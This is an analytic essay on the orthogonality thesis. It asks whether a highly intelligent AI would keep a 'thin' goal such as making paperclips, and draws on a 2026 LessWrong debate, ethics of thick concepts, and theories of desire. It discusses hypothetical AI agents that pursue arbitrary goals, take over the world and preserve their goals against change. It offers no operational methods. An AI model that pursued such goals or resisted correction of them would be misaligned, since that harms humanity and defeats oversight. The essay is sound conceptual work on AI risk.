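# Thin and rich goals: does it matter what a goal-directed AI turns the universe into?

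## Fixed goals, world models and the dispute over worthless goals

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI imagine a machine that pursues one fixed goal far more skillfully than any human could. The stock example is a machine that makes paperclips. Critics call such goals thin, dumb or valueless, and expect that a mind able to take over a planet would also notice that paperclips are not worth making. Defenders of the example reply that we can infer little about a mind's goals from its skill at reaching them. This dispute rests on a less familiar one about whether it matters which odd goal a powerful machine ends up with, or whether all such goals lead to much the same worthless result.

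In May 2026 the two sides debated each other directly on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on AI risk. The writer lumpenspace published *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay about three claims that people tend to conflate: that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, that weird minds are possible, and that a machine which reflects on itself and keeps improving itself would stay bound to a "semantically thin" final goal it happened to pick up in training. Lumpenspace accepts the first two claims but disputes the third, mainly on the ground that competition would favour machines that pursue intelligence itself. Lumpenspace therefore accepts the paperclip story as a reminder that intelligent machines need not share human values, but objects to using it to assume that a machine would keep a dumb goal however long it thought about it.

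One commenter answered with the example of someone who tries in good faith to keep making diamonds while getting smarter and smarter. This person would run into trouble, because learning more physics changes your idea of what a diamond is. But they could go on doing something along those lines, and could end up doing very many different things with the universe. Lumpenspace had dismissed all those differences as thin, dumb or valueless, and the commenter saw no argument for that. The commenter added that "more intelligence" is just as open-ended a target, since there are always more mathematics, more kinds of it, and more ways to be an intelligence.

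Lumpenspace never properly answered the diamond point. Lumpenspace replied that the essay already dealt with most of this, the commenter admitted to having only "kinda read" it, and lumpenspace ended the conversation. Elsewhere in the thread, lumpenspace did defend the word "valueless", arguing that growing intelligence is the only known process that generates new value. The commenter had also noticed an inconsistency in what lumpenspace was arguing against. The essay disputes the claim that a superintelligence *should be expected* to keep a thin goal, while a note that lumpenspace added at the top disputes the claim that it *can*. The difference matters a good deal, and explaining why requires some terminology.

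### Agents, goals and world models

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by their expected results. A chess program is a simple agent that compares its legal moves and plays the one with the best prospects. Its goal, or utility function, is the rule that scores the possible outcomes, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Because this rule doesn't specify how to play, the program also needs a world model, an internal account of what exists and how it changes. In chess, the world model consists of the position on the board and the rules for what can follow it.

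Every world model has an ontology, meaning the kinds of things that make it up. The chess program's ontology consists of pieces, squares and turns. It doesn't include wood, a table or an opponent with feelings, so a programmer who wanted the program to spare its opponent's feelings would have to add those feelings to the model before writing the goal.

Theorists usually write U for the utility function and π for a policy, a full plan of what to do in each situation. The agent calculates an expected score for each policy it considers by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It then carries out the policy with the highest expected score. Suppose U counts paperclips. A safe policy yields 100 for certain, and a risky policy yields 300 with probability one half and otherwise none. The risky policy has an expected score of 150, so the agent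 chooses it. The agent does not consider whether paperclips are worth having at any step of this procedure.

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the reference article behind much of this debate, gives the example of fetching milk from the refrigerator. You might do it because you want to drink the milk or because you want to fetch milk for its own sake, and the job is about equally hard either way. Similarly, a machine whose only terminal goal is to make paperclips can still do excellent science, as long as it can work out that science will lead to more paperclips later.

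The paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent whose only terminal goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. The example works because nobody treasures paperclips, which separates the question of how capable a mind is from the question of whether its aims are any good. Paperclips are also a placeholder. One early reader of lumpenspace's draft predicted complaints that the essay took them too literally, when they stand for any goal that humans would not care about, such as filling space with the shapes of smiles.

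The diamond maximiser is a related example with a different purpose. Diamond has a short physical description (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others), so the example sets aside the difficulty of describing human values. It leaves the questions of how to get an agent to care about things in the outside world, and what happens to that goal when the agent's model of those things changes. Theorists call it an ontological crisis when an agent adopts a better ontology in which its old goal no longer has a clear meaning.

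### The orthogonality thesis

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, meaning that one can vary without the other. In a passage quoted by Jessica Taylor, he holds that almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined" with almost any final goal. Taylor, a critic of this orthogonality thesis, finds "could in principle" ambiguous. Perhaps every combination exists mathematically, but some are much more natural and likely than others.

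Most people in the 2026 thread had in mind the wording of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who edited the Arbital article with others. His *Orthogonality Thesis* begins with the general claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal" and then distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of it.

- The weak form: because making paperclips is a tractable goal, an agent that pursues it exists "somewhere in the design space."
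- The strong form: this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, or have odd defects in how it reflects on itself; "the agent is as tractable as the goal."

"Tractable" means that it is computationally feasible for a mind to estimate how many paperclips a given policy would produce and to search for a policy that would produce many.

Yudkowsky explains the strong form of the thesis by imagining rich aliens who offer humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in building factories, planning ahead and remembering to eat lunch. The strong thesis holds that whatever a mind could achieve for the aliens' money, some other mind could achieve at least as well because it wants paperclips for their own sake. The thesis would be false if a mind could go on wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and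 if that failure made it stupider than the mind working for pay. It would also be in doubt if the question "how do I make sure that I go on pursuing U?" turned out to be specially hard for every U except kindness to all sentient life. Yudkowsky says he means the thesis as a claim about how things are in practice, not as one made true by a convenient definition of "optimization problem".

The thesis does not cover every goal. It excludes goals that nobody could work out how to achieve, however much they were paid, such as making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero, or making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. It also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about. A commenter in the 2026 thread gave the example of covering the universe in paperclips while believing that 4 is prime, which seems much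 harder to build than its one-line description suggests. The thesis also does not require every kind of agent to be able to hold every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent, can care only about functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and Yudkowsky grants that it would not be easy to make it care about large diamonds in the environment.

Both forms are claims about which designs are possible, not about how likely each goal is to arise. They are not predictions about which goals a company's training methods will produce, or which goals would win out among competing machines. They also have no ethical implication that paperclips are as good as people, even if a paperclip maximiser could exist. The commenter who came up with the 4-is-prime example called it trivially false that minds grown in competition are as likely to have one goal as any other.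 Still, lumpenspace did not invent the stronger reading. Someone in the thread quoted an informal poll from the Effective Altruism Forum about what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or an extremely weak one. The sample was small, but the respondents were not random members of the public.

The thesis asserts only existence, but Yudkowsky argues that it matters because two practical claims rest on it. People could build a nice AI, and they could also try and fail, in which case the AI would not decide to be nice on its own. The thesis is meant to rule out stories in which the outcome is the same whatever the builders do, for example because every AI ends up caring only about its own survival, or because every AI reflects on its goal of making paperclips, finds it stupid and comes to value all sentient life.

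The oldest argument for the thesis is that there are so many possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that none of them has some property has that many chances to be false. But as Arbital concedes, the same reasoning implies that some possible minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, and one might reasonably suspect such minds of being weak or broken. The number of possible minds therefore supports the claim that a mind with a given goal could exist, but gives little support to the strong form of the thesis, which depends on more specific arguments about whether a capable agent would keep its goal.

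Yudkowsky put 99% on the strong form of the thesis. In the comments that Arbital preserves, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought this was far too high. They disagreed partly because they had different standards in mind. Yudkowsky's test was whether a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which any handicap must shrink towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. But even if 50% efficiency were enough, he would only call the thesis "very likely". If it failed, he thought "human values" would be less likely to survive than paperclips, because perhaps only goals resembling an internal reward signal can survive in powerful systems. That would be bad news for anyone hoping to give a machine good goals. Lumpenspace, by contrast, expects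 the silly goals to be the ones that disappear.

Lumpenspace names the two readings behind the ambiguity Taylor noticed. Logical orthogonality is the claim that a genius paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, which lumpenspace fully concedes. Empirical orthogonality is the claim that arbitrary dumb goals remain the plausible end point after realistic training, self-modification and competition, which lumpenspace disputes. On that description, the essay leaves the weak thesis untouched. Despite its title, most of it doesn't bear on the strong thesis either, because losing to competitors doesn't prove that a design was twisted or defective.

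Lumpenspace comes closer to challenging the strong thesis in arguing that a paperclip maximiser must do extra work to keep translating between its latest physics and a rough human-scale notion of bent wire. That may be true, but the engineer whom the aliens pay per paperclip must also work out what counts as a paperclip under the new physics. The extra work would count against the strong thesis only if the mind that wants paperclips had to do it and the mind that makes them for money did not, and the essay gives no reason to expect that.

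### Three questions inside the dispute

The orthogonality thesis settles less of the dispute than either side sometimes supposes. Someone can accept both forms of the thesis and still wonder whether lumpenspace or the diamond commenter is right. Their disagreement divides into three questions.

1. **What makes a goal thin?** Lumpenspace moves freely between "thin", "dumb", "stupid" and "valueless". These are different properties. "Let nobody suffer" is about as short as "make paperclips", and few people would call it pointless. An instruction to carve one particular string of a billion random digits into the Moon is enormously long and has no point at all.
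2. **Do the outcomes differ enough to matter?** The commenter's claim was about content, that a universe can go very many ways. "Valueless" is a claim about worth, and it needs a standard of worth to go with it. One could agree that two diamond-filled universes differ in endless detail and still not care which of them comes about.
3. **Does a goal survive a change of world model?** Someone might first describe diamond as a hard, glittering stone, later as a lattice of carbon atoms, and later still in terms of a physics that has no atoms at the bottom. Lumpenspace and the commenter both accept that such shifts cause trouble. They differ over whether anything recognisable as the original goal comes out at the other end.

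Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A machine might keep its paperclip goal through every revolution in physics and fill the universe with things that nobody has reason to want. It might also lose the goal in the first such revolution and drift towards something wonderful, or towards something worse than paperclips. On whether goals survive, at least, lumpenspace has said that it would count against the essay's view if increasingly capable models kept to their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.

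## Thick and thin concepts, and what it means to call a goal thin

Moral philosophers were using the word "thin" long before anyone applied it to paperclip maximisers. Bernard Williams introduced the label in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate something while describing very little of it. Thick concepts, such as cruel, brave, generous, selfish, tactful and rude, describe and evaluate at once. If a friend tells you that her neighbour did something bad, you learn little more than that she disapproves. If she tells you that he did something cruel, you also learn that somebody suffered and that he didn't mind, or enjoyed it.

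Williams held that a thick concept is both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". For example, the facts settle whether an act is cruel, and if it is, you usually have a reason not to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that this definition isn't neutral, because moral realists think the facts also settle what is good. Examples of thick concepts, such as cruelty, are less controversial than the definition.

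The concept of a paperclip is neither thick nor thin in this sense. Like gold, wombat and beer, it is purely descriptive. By Williams's standard, the thinnest goal would be "do whatever is good", which hardly anyone would call dumb. So critics who call a paperclip maximiser's goal thin must mean something else, or several other things. The philosophers' argument about thick concepts is still relevant, because much of it recurs in recent proposals for giving human values to an AI.

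### Whether "cruel" splits into two parts

Separabilists think a thick concept consists of a description and an evaluation that can in principle be separated. On this view, rude might mean something like "bad for causing offence by showing a lack of respect". Inseparabilists, including Williams, think the two cannot be separated and that no such translation captures the concept.

The best-known argument on the inseparabilist side comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who thinks that "cruel" can't be split into a neutral description and a negative attitude. If it could, and the description fitted all cruel acts and no others, somebody could learn the description alone and sort acts into cruel and not cruel exactly as we do, without grasping what is bad about cruelty. McDowell thinks nobody could do this. A beating, a joke about a child's stammer and a deliberate silence have little in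 common as physical events. An outsider with no feeling for why we object to them could memorise our past verdicts, but wouldn't know which new cases to count as cruel.

Separabilists reply that the description doesn't have to pick out the cruel acts on its own. Stephan Burton suggested that selfish means, roughly, bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting yourself before others. Not every instance counts: you might not be selfish for taking a benefit that two other people could each have had, but you might be if seven could have. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka go further and put an evaluation inside the description. In their sketch, an act is courageous if somebody accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and the act is good for that reason. McDowell's outsider couldn't apply this concept either, because that takes a view about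 which goods are worth a risk, but the concept still has separate parts, including "good".

I think this reply works against the claim that McDowell has proved the two inseparable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same conclusion. The reply also raises a difficulty for Burton's version. If you already need to understand selfishness to tell which instances of self-preference count, the analysis is circular.

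For anyone who wants to give a machine human values, the case of the outsider matters more than whether thick concepts can be separated into description and evaluation. Both sides of that debate can accept that a list of past judgements, with a neutral description of them, may not be enough to show an outsider how to judge new cases. It could be enough if the cases share a neutral pattern that a learner can pick up from examples. Water turned out to be H₂O, which nobody could have worked out from the meaning of the word, and all cruel acts might similarly share a neutral pattern even if nobody can state it. Philosophers who accept "shapelessness" deny that any such pattern exists.

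A thick concept can also be a bad one. Lewd and chaste are thick concepts, and many people reject the sexual morality that comes with them. A machine that tried to maximise chastity would have a thick goal, but few of us would want to live with it.

### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, borrow the word for a proposal about AI. They argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to do what its operator intends, because the operator may be a company whose aims conflict with what people value. They want to align AI systems and institutions together, and they think the usual ways of writing down values are inadequate for this.

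A common way to represent what someone values is a utility function or a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from best to worst. Critics mainly object that a ranking mixes values with everything else that affects choice, such as impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether they are driven by ambition or by pressure from other people. On a social media platform, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for the recommender system, a count of daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market.

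A ranking also leaves out reasons. It can record that a woman puts honesty above convenience, but not that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. This matters most when people disagree. One group may hold that free speech helps people find the truth, and another that harmful speech threatens human dignity. They could debate these reasons and perhaps make progress, but a preference-based system records only two opposite rankings, as if the groups had different tastes in food.

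The newer alternative is to write values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do in the constitutions and specifications for their language models. Edelman and colleagues object that text alone doesn't specify what a value is or how values relate to each other, so everything depends on how the model interprets it. They mention AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs, and vague principles that need constant patching because they fail in new contexts.

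They propose requirements that many methods could meet. A thick model of value should distinguish lasting values from cravings and fads, and a change of mind that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation. It should represent shared norms and collective goods as well as individual wants. It should also include the reasons behind a value, so that a system can work out what the value implies in unforeseen situations. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains language without dictating what anyone says. One existing approach treats values as "attentional policies", which describe a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing by it. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible.

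There isn't much evidence yet that thick models work. Edelman and colleagues write that emerging research shows they are viable, and describe uses in five areas, including AI negotiators, markets and democratic regulation. But in comparing the three approaches, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The comparison is also unfair, because it sets endless scrolling on real platforms against assistants and democratic agents that mostly don't exist yet.

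Other writers on alignment use the word in their own ways. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of highly cited papers in the field, asks of each paper whether its conception of values is thick or thin. The reviewers take the distinction from anthropology, where a thick description explains what an action means to the people who perform it. Such a description needn't evaluate anything, so this is not quite Williams's distinction. (The reviewers had also assumed that papers about "value alignment" would engage with human values, so their first draft of the questions didn't ask whether they did.)

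*Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* calls honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness thin. But honesty looks thick by Williams's standard, since honest people do something fairly specific and we normally admire them for it. The essay makes a better point when it argues that a test measures very little of what we mean by honesty if it checks only whether a model avoided a factual falsehood.

### How much preferences leave out

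Two contributors to the full-stack paper had already helped to make a longer case against preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise a cluster of four assumptions:

- People act, at least roughly, so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- An AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
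- An AI aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Their objection to the first assumption is that human motivation starts with reasons and values, from which people construct their preferences. Some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be weighed on a common scale. Someone torn between caring for a sick parent and taking a job abroad may neither rank one above the other nor think them equally good, and a single number for each option can't represent that.

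It is also hard to read preferences off behaviour. A common model in machine learning assumes that a person picks option c with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Take two options with utilities of 1 and 0. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If β is 1, she picks the better option about 73% of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99% of the time. But reversing the signs of both U and β leaves all these probabilities unchanged. The same behaviour therefore fits a person who tries to get what she wants and a person who wants the opposite and keeps trying not to get it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out absurd readings like the second.

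As for the assumption about rational agents, expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so a paperclip maximiser can meet its standard of rationality perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather hold each AI system to norms that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the system's stakeholders negotiate them.

The best defence of preferences starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose you can compare any two gambles, and your preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which you prefer, and that whenever you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to you as B. Then there is a utility function U such that you always prefer the gamble with the higher expected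 U.

The theorem assumes nothing about what you care about. If you value honesty for the trust it makes possible, a utility function can give different scores to outcomes with and without trust. Edelman and colleagues come close to granting this when they write that utility functions can't encode justifications "without impractically large state spaces". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise their preferences "wildly successful" as the basis of modern economics. But the theorem doesn't cover the person torn between parent and job, because she can't compare her two options.

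Defenders have also tried to repair the weak points by excluding choices made under addiction, correcting preferences for bias, or adding people's preferences about their own preferences. Edelman and colleagues answer that somebody still has to decide which conditions distort a choice, and that the ranking can't settle this. That seems right, but it applies to thick models as well, since somebody must also decide that love is a legitimate value and a craving is not. McDowell's outsider is a bigger problem for preferences. Even if some U fits everything a person values, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it, and her past choices may not be enough to work out how it scores situations that have never come up.

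If a goal is thin because it is only a score with no reasons attached, then every expected-utility maximiser has a thin goal, including one whose utility function captures everything people care about. This definition doesn't single out paperclips, so Lumpenspace can hardly have meant "thin" in this sense.

### Five ways for a goal to be thin

People who call a machine's goal thin seem to mean one or more of five things, and they rarely say which.

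They may mean that the goal is short to state. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. For a goal, this is the length of the shortest program that can score any outcome you describe to it. LessWrong's *Complexity of Value* presents the thesis that human values are highly complex by this measure. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health, knowledge, friendship, adventure and good reputation, and ends with "etc." Arbital's *Complexity of value* puts the thesis as a claim that the list won't fit into one page of Python code. The measure depends partly on the programming language. The paperclip goal is very short in a language with a built-in command for recognising paperclips, but takes many more lines in one that mentions only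 particles.

They may instead mean that the goal relies on a coarse everyday concept. "Paperclip" is clear enough for use in an office, where nobody has to decide whether a clip still counts as one if it is too small to see or if there is no paper left for it to hold.

A goal might also be thin because it was an unintended product of training. Human values may have a similar history. One hypothesis in the LessWrong article is that the pressures of natural selection gave rise to separate psychological drives, which keep operating whether or not we know or care what they evolved to do.

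Another complaint is that a fulfilled goal would contain nothing of worth. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* similarly claims that any future that doesn't inherit human morals in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth".

Finally, the holder may see no reason for the goal. Philosophers have invented odd characters with such desires. No terminal goal serves a further goal, but most people can still say something about what makes a terminal goal like friendship worth wanting.

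The following table applies each sense to six goals.

| Goal | Short to state? | Coarse everyday concept? | Arose by accident? | Nothing of worth in it? | Holder sees no reason for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | Yes, in English | Yes | Depends; somebody might order it | Yes, by almost any human standard | Yes |
| Write out digits of pi | Yes | No, each digit is exact | Depends | Very nearly | Yes |
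| Fill space with uniform pleasure | In words, yes; nobody has an exact definition of pleasure | Yes | Depends; some people would choose it | Disputed | No, if the holder thinks pleasure is the one good |
| Become ever more intelligent | In words, yes; no agreed definition | Yes | Depends; competition might favour it | Disputed | No, since intelligence helps with most other things |
| Have friendships | One word, but long once you spell it out | Yes | Probably, through natural selection | No | No |
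| Maximise a very long random utility function | No | No | Yes, unless somebody drew it on purpose | Almost certainly | Yes |

The random utility function is a more extreme case than the random digits carved into the Moon. It is a table that gives a random score to every possible state of the universe. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the table can reproduce it, so by Kolmogorov's measure this goal may be more complex than everything humans care about. In the comments on Dmytry's LessWrong post *Complexity based moral values*, one participant remarked that we don't consider something complex if it is entirely random, and another asked for a definition of complexity. A commenter also told Dmytry that humans do value complex things, but that the complexity is a result and "not something to strive for in and of itself."

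Friendship shares two of the supposed defects of paperclips. It is a rough human-scale concept, and we probably care about it because of how our ancestors happened to evolve. If learning better physics made an agent drop goals that rest on rough concepts, it would be more likely to drop friendship than the digits of pi. So lumpenspace's complaint about translating "bent wire" into new physics also applies to much of what we most want a machine to preserve.

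The goal of filling the universe with uniform pleasure is short to describe, but not necessarily worthless. The Alignment Forum describes orgasmium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss, and notes that some people would welcome a universe of it while others would not. This disagreement goes back to an old one in ethics between monists and pluralists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains that monist utilitarians believe in a single value, such as happiness, and must value friendship only insofar as it contributes to that value. Pluralists believe in several values that don't reduce to one another.

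Arbital supports the pluralist reading by arguing that freedom and happiness often go together in everyday life, but a powerful machine whose only goal was happiness would find it more effective to create a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. A convinced hedonist can accept every step of this argument and be delighted with the result. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss perfect bliss by reflex. The goal of maximizing happiness is about as short as the paperclip goal, but whether it is worthwhile is still an open question.

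According to the LessWrong article, people who exclaim "What a dumb goal!" at the paperclip maximiser have brains that rank paperclips very low, and they expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to share that ranking. A paperclip maximiser could agree with us about morality and know exactly which actions are kind, yet care only about which ones produce paperclips. That leaves open whether reflection could undermine such a goal in some other way.

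### Simple goals and complicated worlds

Calling a goal thin also suggests that it would produce a monotonous universe. Wei Dai argues in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that complex values can also produce a simple future. Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with orgasmium. As long as the alien can't satisfy this desire, it behaves much like anyone else. But if it passes its values to a superintelligent machine, the resulting universe is rather simple, even though the alien's values are no less complex than ours.

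Dai suspects that something like this could be true of humans. A galaxy's resources may easily satisfy most of what we want, and the few desires that keep growing with resources would then shape nearly everything else.

Dai also notes that simple values can lead to complex outcomes. The goal of winning at Go takes a few lines to state, but people have written very elaborate programs to achieve it. Filling the universe with orgasmium would presumably require interstellar travel, vast engineering and a way to deal with any civilisation that objected. But most of this would be a means to the goal and might disappear once the universe was filled, so it doesn't show that the finished world would be complex.

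By Kolmogorov's measure there is even a limit on how complicated the best outcome must be. Take a finite set X of possible outcomes, and let x* be the one that U scores highest, or the first on the list if several tie. A short program could go through the whole set, score every outcome and print the winner. So

K(x*) ≤ K(U) + K(X) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that covers the search program and the cost of joining the parts. A simple goal over a simply described set of outcomes therefore always has at least one best outcome that is simple in this technical sense.

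But a world that is simple in this sense can look complicated. A short program can generate the digits of pi, which show no obvious pattern. In the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a few fixed rules, one starting pattern of five cells keeps changing for more than a thousand steps before it settles down. Many outcomes can also tie for best. An agent that wants exactly ten thousand paperclips and nothing else is indifferent among all the universes that contain exactly that many, and most of those universes are very complicated. A real agent also starts from a particular galaxy, with its stars in particular places, so describing the set X of outcomes it can reach may take an enormous amount of information.

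The inequality also sets only an upper limit on the outcome's complexity, so an outcome can be far simpler than the goal. A random utility function that takes more bits to write down than all of human culture might give its highest score to empty space.

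## Whether an intelligent agent would keep a goal that has no point

Few goals are as pointless as a random utility function that gives its top score to empty space. You might expect a mind clever enough to achieve such a goal to see that there is no point to it, and then to want something else. Much of the impatience with the paperclip maximiser comes from this expectation, which rests on three premises:

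1. The goal has no reason behind it.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will notice this.
3. Once the agent notices, it will stop wanting the goal.

If all three premises are true, no sufficiently intelligent agent will keep such a goal for long. The argument relies only on reflection, so it doesn't require new concepts or competition to change what the agent wants. The second premise looks fairly safe if "notice" means that the machine knows how it got its goal and what people think of that goal. A machine that understands humans well enough to outwit them will know that they find its paperclip goal absurd. The other two premises are harder to defend.

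### Wanting something for no reason

Since no terminal goal serves a further purpose, the first premise has to mean that nothing about the goal makes it worth wanting.

The classic example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man says he wants a saucer of mud. When you ask what for, he replies that he just wants it. Anscombe thinks you would try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he enjoys it, or he would like something to call his own. He could end the questions by saying he finds mud pleasant. But if he rejects every suggestion and tells you that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, Anscombe calls his answer "fair nonsense". Her complaint is that we can't make sense of his claim to want the mud, not that he is stupid or wicked.

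Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) describes a man who tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and silence doesn't bother him. Quinn concludes that this disposition doesn't give the man even a weak reason to turn on radios. Some philosophers in the tradition of David Hume, who hold that reasons come from desires, reply that the example persuades us only because the man feels nothing. If the thought of a playing radio pleased him and the thought of a silent one upset him, he would seem to have at least a rudimentary reason.

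In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent, and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes the man avoid people. But if the man does enjoy counting grass, and nothing can change that, Rawls accepts that it is good for him and that a rational plan for his life would centre on it.

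Rawls's man does mathematics to pay for his counting, much as a paperclip maximiser would do science to get more paperclips. But people who tell the paperclip story usually don't say whether the machine enjoys anything. If it does, it is like Rawls's man and has whatever reason enjoyment provides. If it doesn't, it is closer to Quinn's man, and the first premise is much easier to accept.

### The guise of the good

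Philosophers often use Anscombe's example to support a doctrine called the guise of the good, which holds that to desire something is to see some good in it. Francesco Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* follows the doctrine from Plato and Aristotle to the present. "Good" here can mean many things, such as pleasant, beautiful, useful or the lesser evil, and needn't mean morally good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, points out that a psychopath may pursue what he thinks good without caring about morality. So even if the doctrine is true of machines, they needn't be ethical.

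The claim that you can't desire a thing without seeing some good in it bears on the third premise. If it's true, an agent that stops seeing any good in paperclips must also stop desiring them. This still leaves two possibilities for a paperclip maximiser.

One possibility is that the agent never saw any good in paperclips, and so doesn't strictly desire them. It only has a disposition to make them, as Quinn's man has a disposition to turn on radios. This isn't very reassuring, because a disposition can still direct a lot of clever planning toward making paperclips, whether or not we call it a desire. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and still get it to pursue any given goal.

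The other possibility is that the machine does see paperclips as good. Orsi's survey says the doctrine allows this, since someone can see good in a thing that is in no way good. Anscombe was stricter. According to a passage quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), she thought a person could be wrong about whether a thing has the good quality he sees in it, but the quality must really be a form of good. On her view, you can want a saucer of mud because you wrongly believe it will cure your rash, since health is a real good. A machine that prizes paperclips only for being paperclips doesn't meet that condition, so Anscombe would presumably deny that it wants them.

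On the looser version, the machine has made a mistake. Whether a very intelligent machine would correct it depends on what "seeing as good" involves. If it is a belief, evidence and argument might remove it. But Tenenbaum and several other defenders of the doctrine think a desire is more like a visual appearance. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal, and the lines still look unequal after you have measured them. In an example from Gary Watson, a losing squash player feels an urge to smash his racket against his opponent, although he sees no value in doing so. On the appearance view, hitting the opponent seems good to him even though he believes it isn't. A paperclip maximiser could likewise conclude that paperclips are worthless while they still seemed good to it, and it might then act on the appearance rather than the conclusion.

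The doctrine may also be false. Augustine wrote that he stole pears because stealing was wrong, which looks like wanting something for its badness. Michael Stocker's examples include depressed people who judge that something is good but have no motivation to pursue it. These cases are a problem for anyone who hopes that a machine would move on from paperclips to something better, because the machine could give up paperclips, recognise that happiness is good, and still do nothing to promote it.

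Kieran Setiya has a more general argument against the doctrine. People often act on considerations that don't make their action good, and Setiya asks why someone couldn't know this about his own action and do it anyway. A machine might then think, "I am bending this wire because that will make a paperclip, which is no reason to do it", and continue bending. Tenenbaum replies that two claims can be compatible even if you can't believe both about yourself. It may be raining while you don't believe that it is, but you can hardly believe "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining." This reply shows that you can't always believe two things together just because both could be true of you, but it doesn't prove that the machine's thought is impossible. Tenenbaum regards the exchange of examples as a stalemate that only principled arguments could break.

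On the most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only essential feature of a desire is a disposition to act. If Nora is disposed to get herself some tea, she desires tea, whatever she thinks or feels about it. On this theory, Quinn's man really wants the radios on, and a paperclip maximiser really wants paperclips, even if it sees no value in them. Noticing that they are worthless then gives it no particular motivation to stop.

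### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known example of a preference that seems irrational although its holder has made no factual mistake. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, even though when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. He knows exactly how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that the names of the days are only a convention.

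Parfit thinks this man is irrational, and uses the case to argue against the view that you are rational as long as your preferences are consistent and well informed. He gives the man all the relevant information, and the man stays indifferent, so it is strange that people sometimes cite the case as evidence that a superintelligence would recognize a pointless goal and drop it. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach one's ends, and the man might be superb at all of these.

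Suppose the man could also rewrite his own preferences. On any day but Tuesday, he would not want to start caring about Tuesdays, because he would then move pain from a day that doesn't matter to him onto days that do. On Tuesday he cares about that day's pain but is still indifferent to next Tuesday's, so he would not want to change then either.

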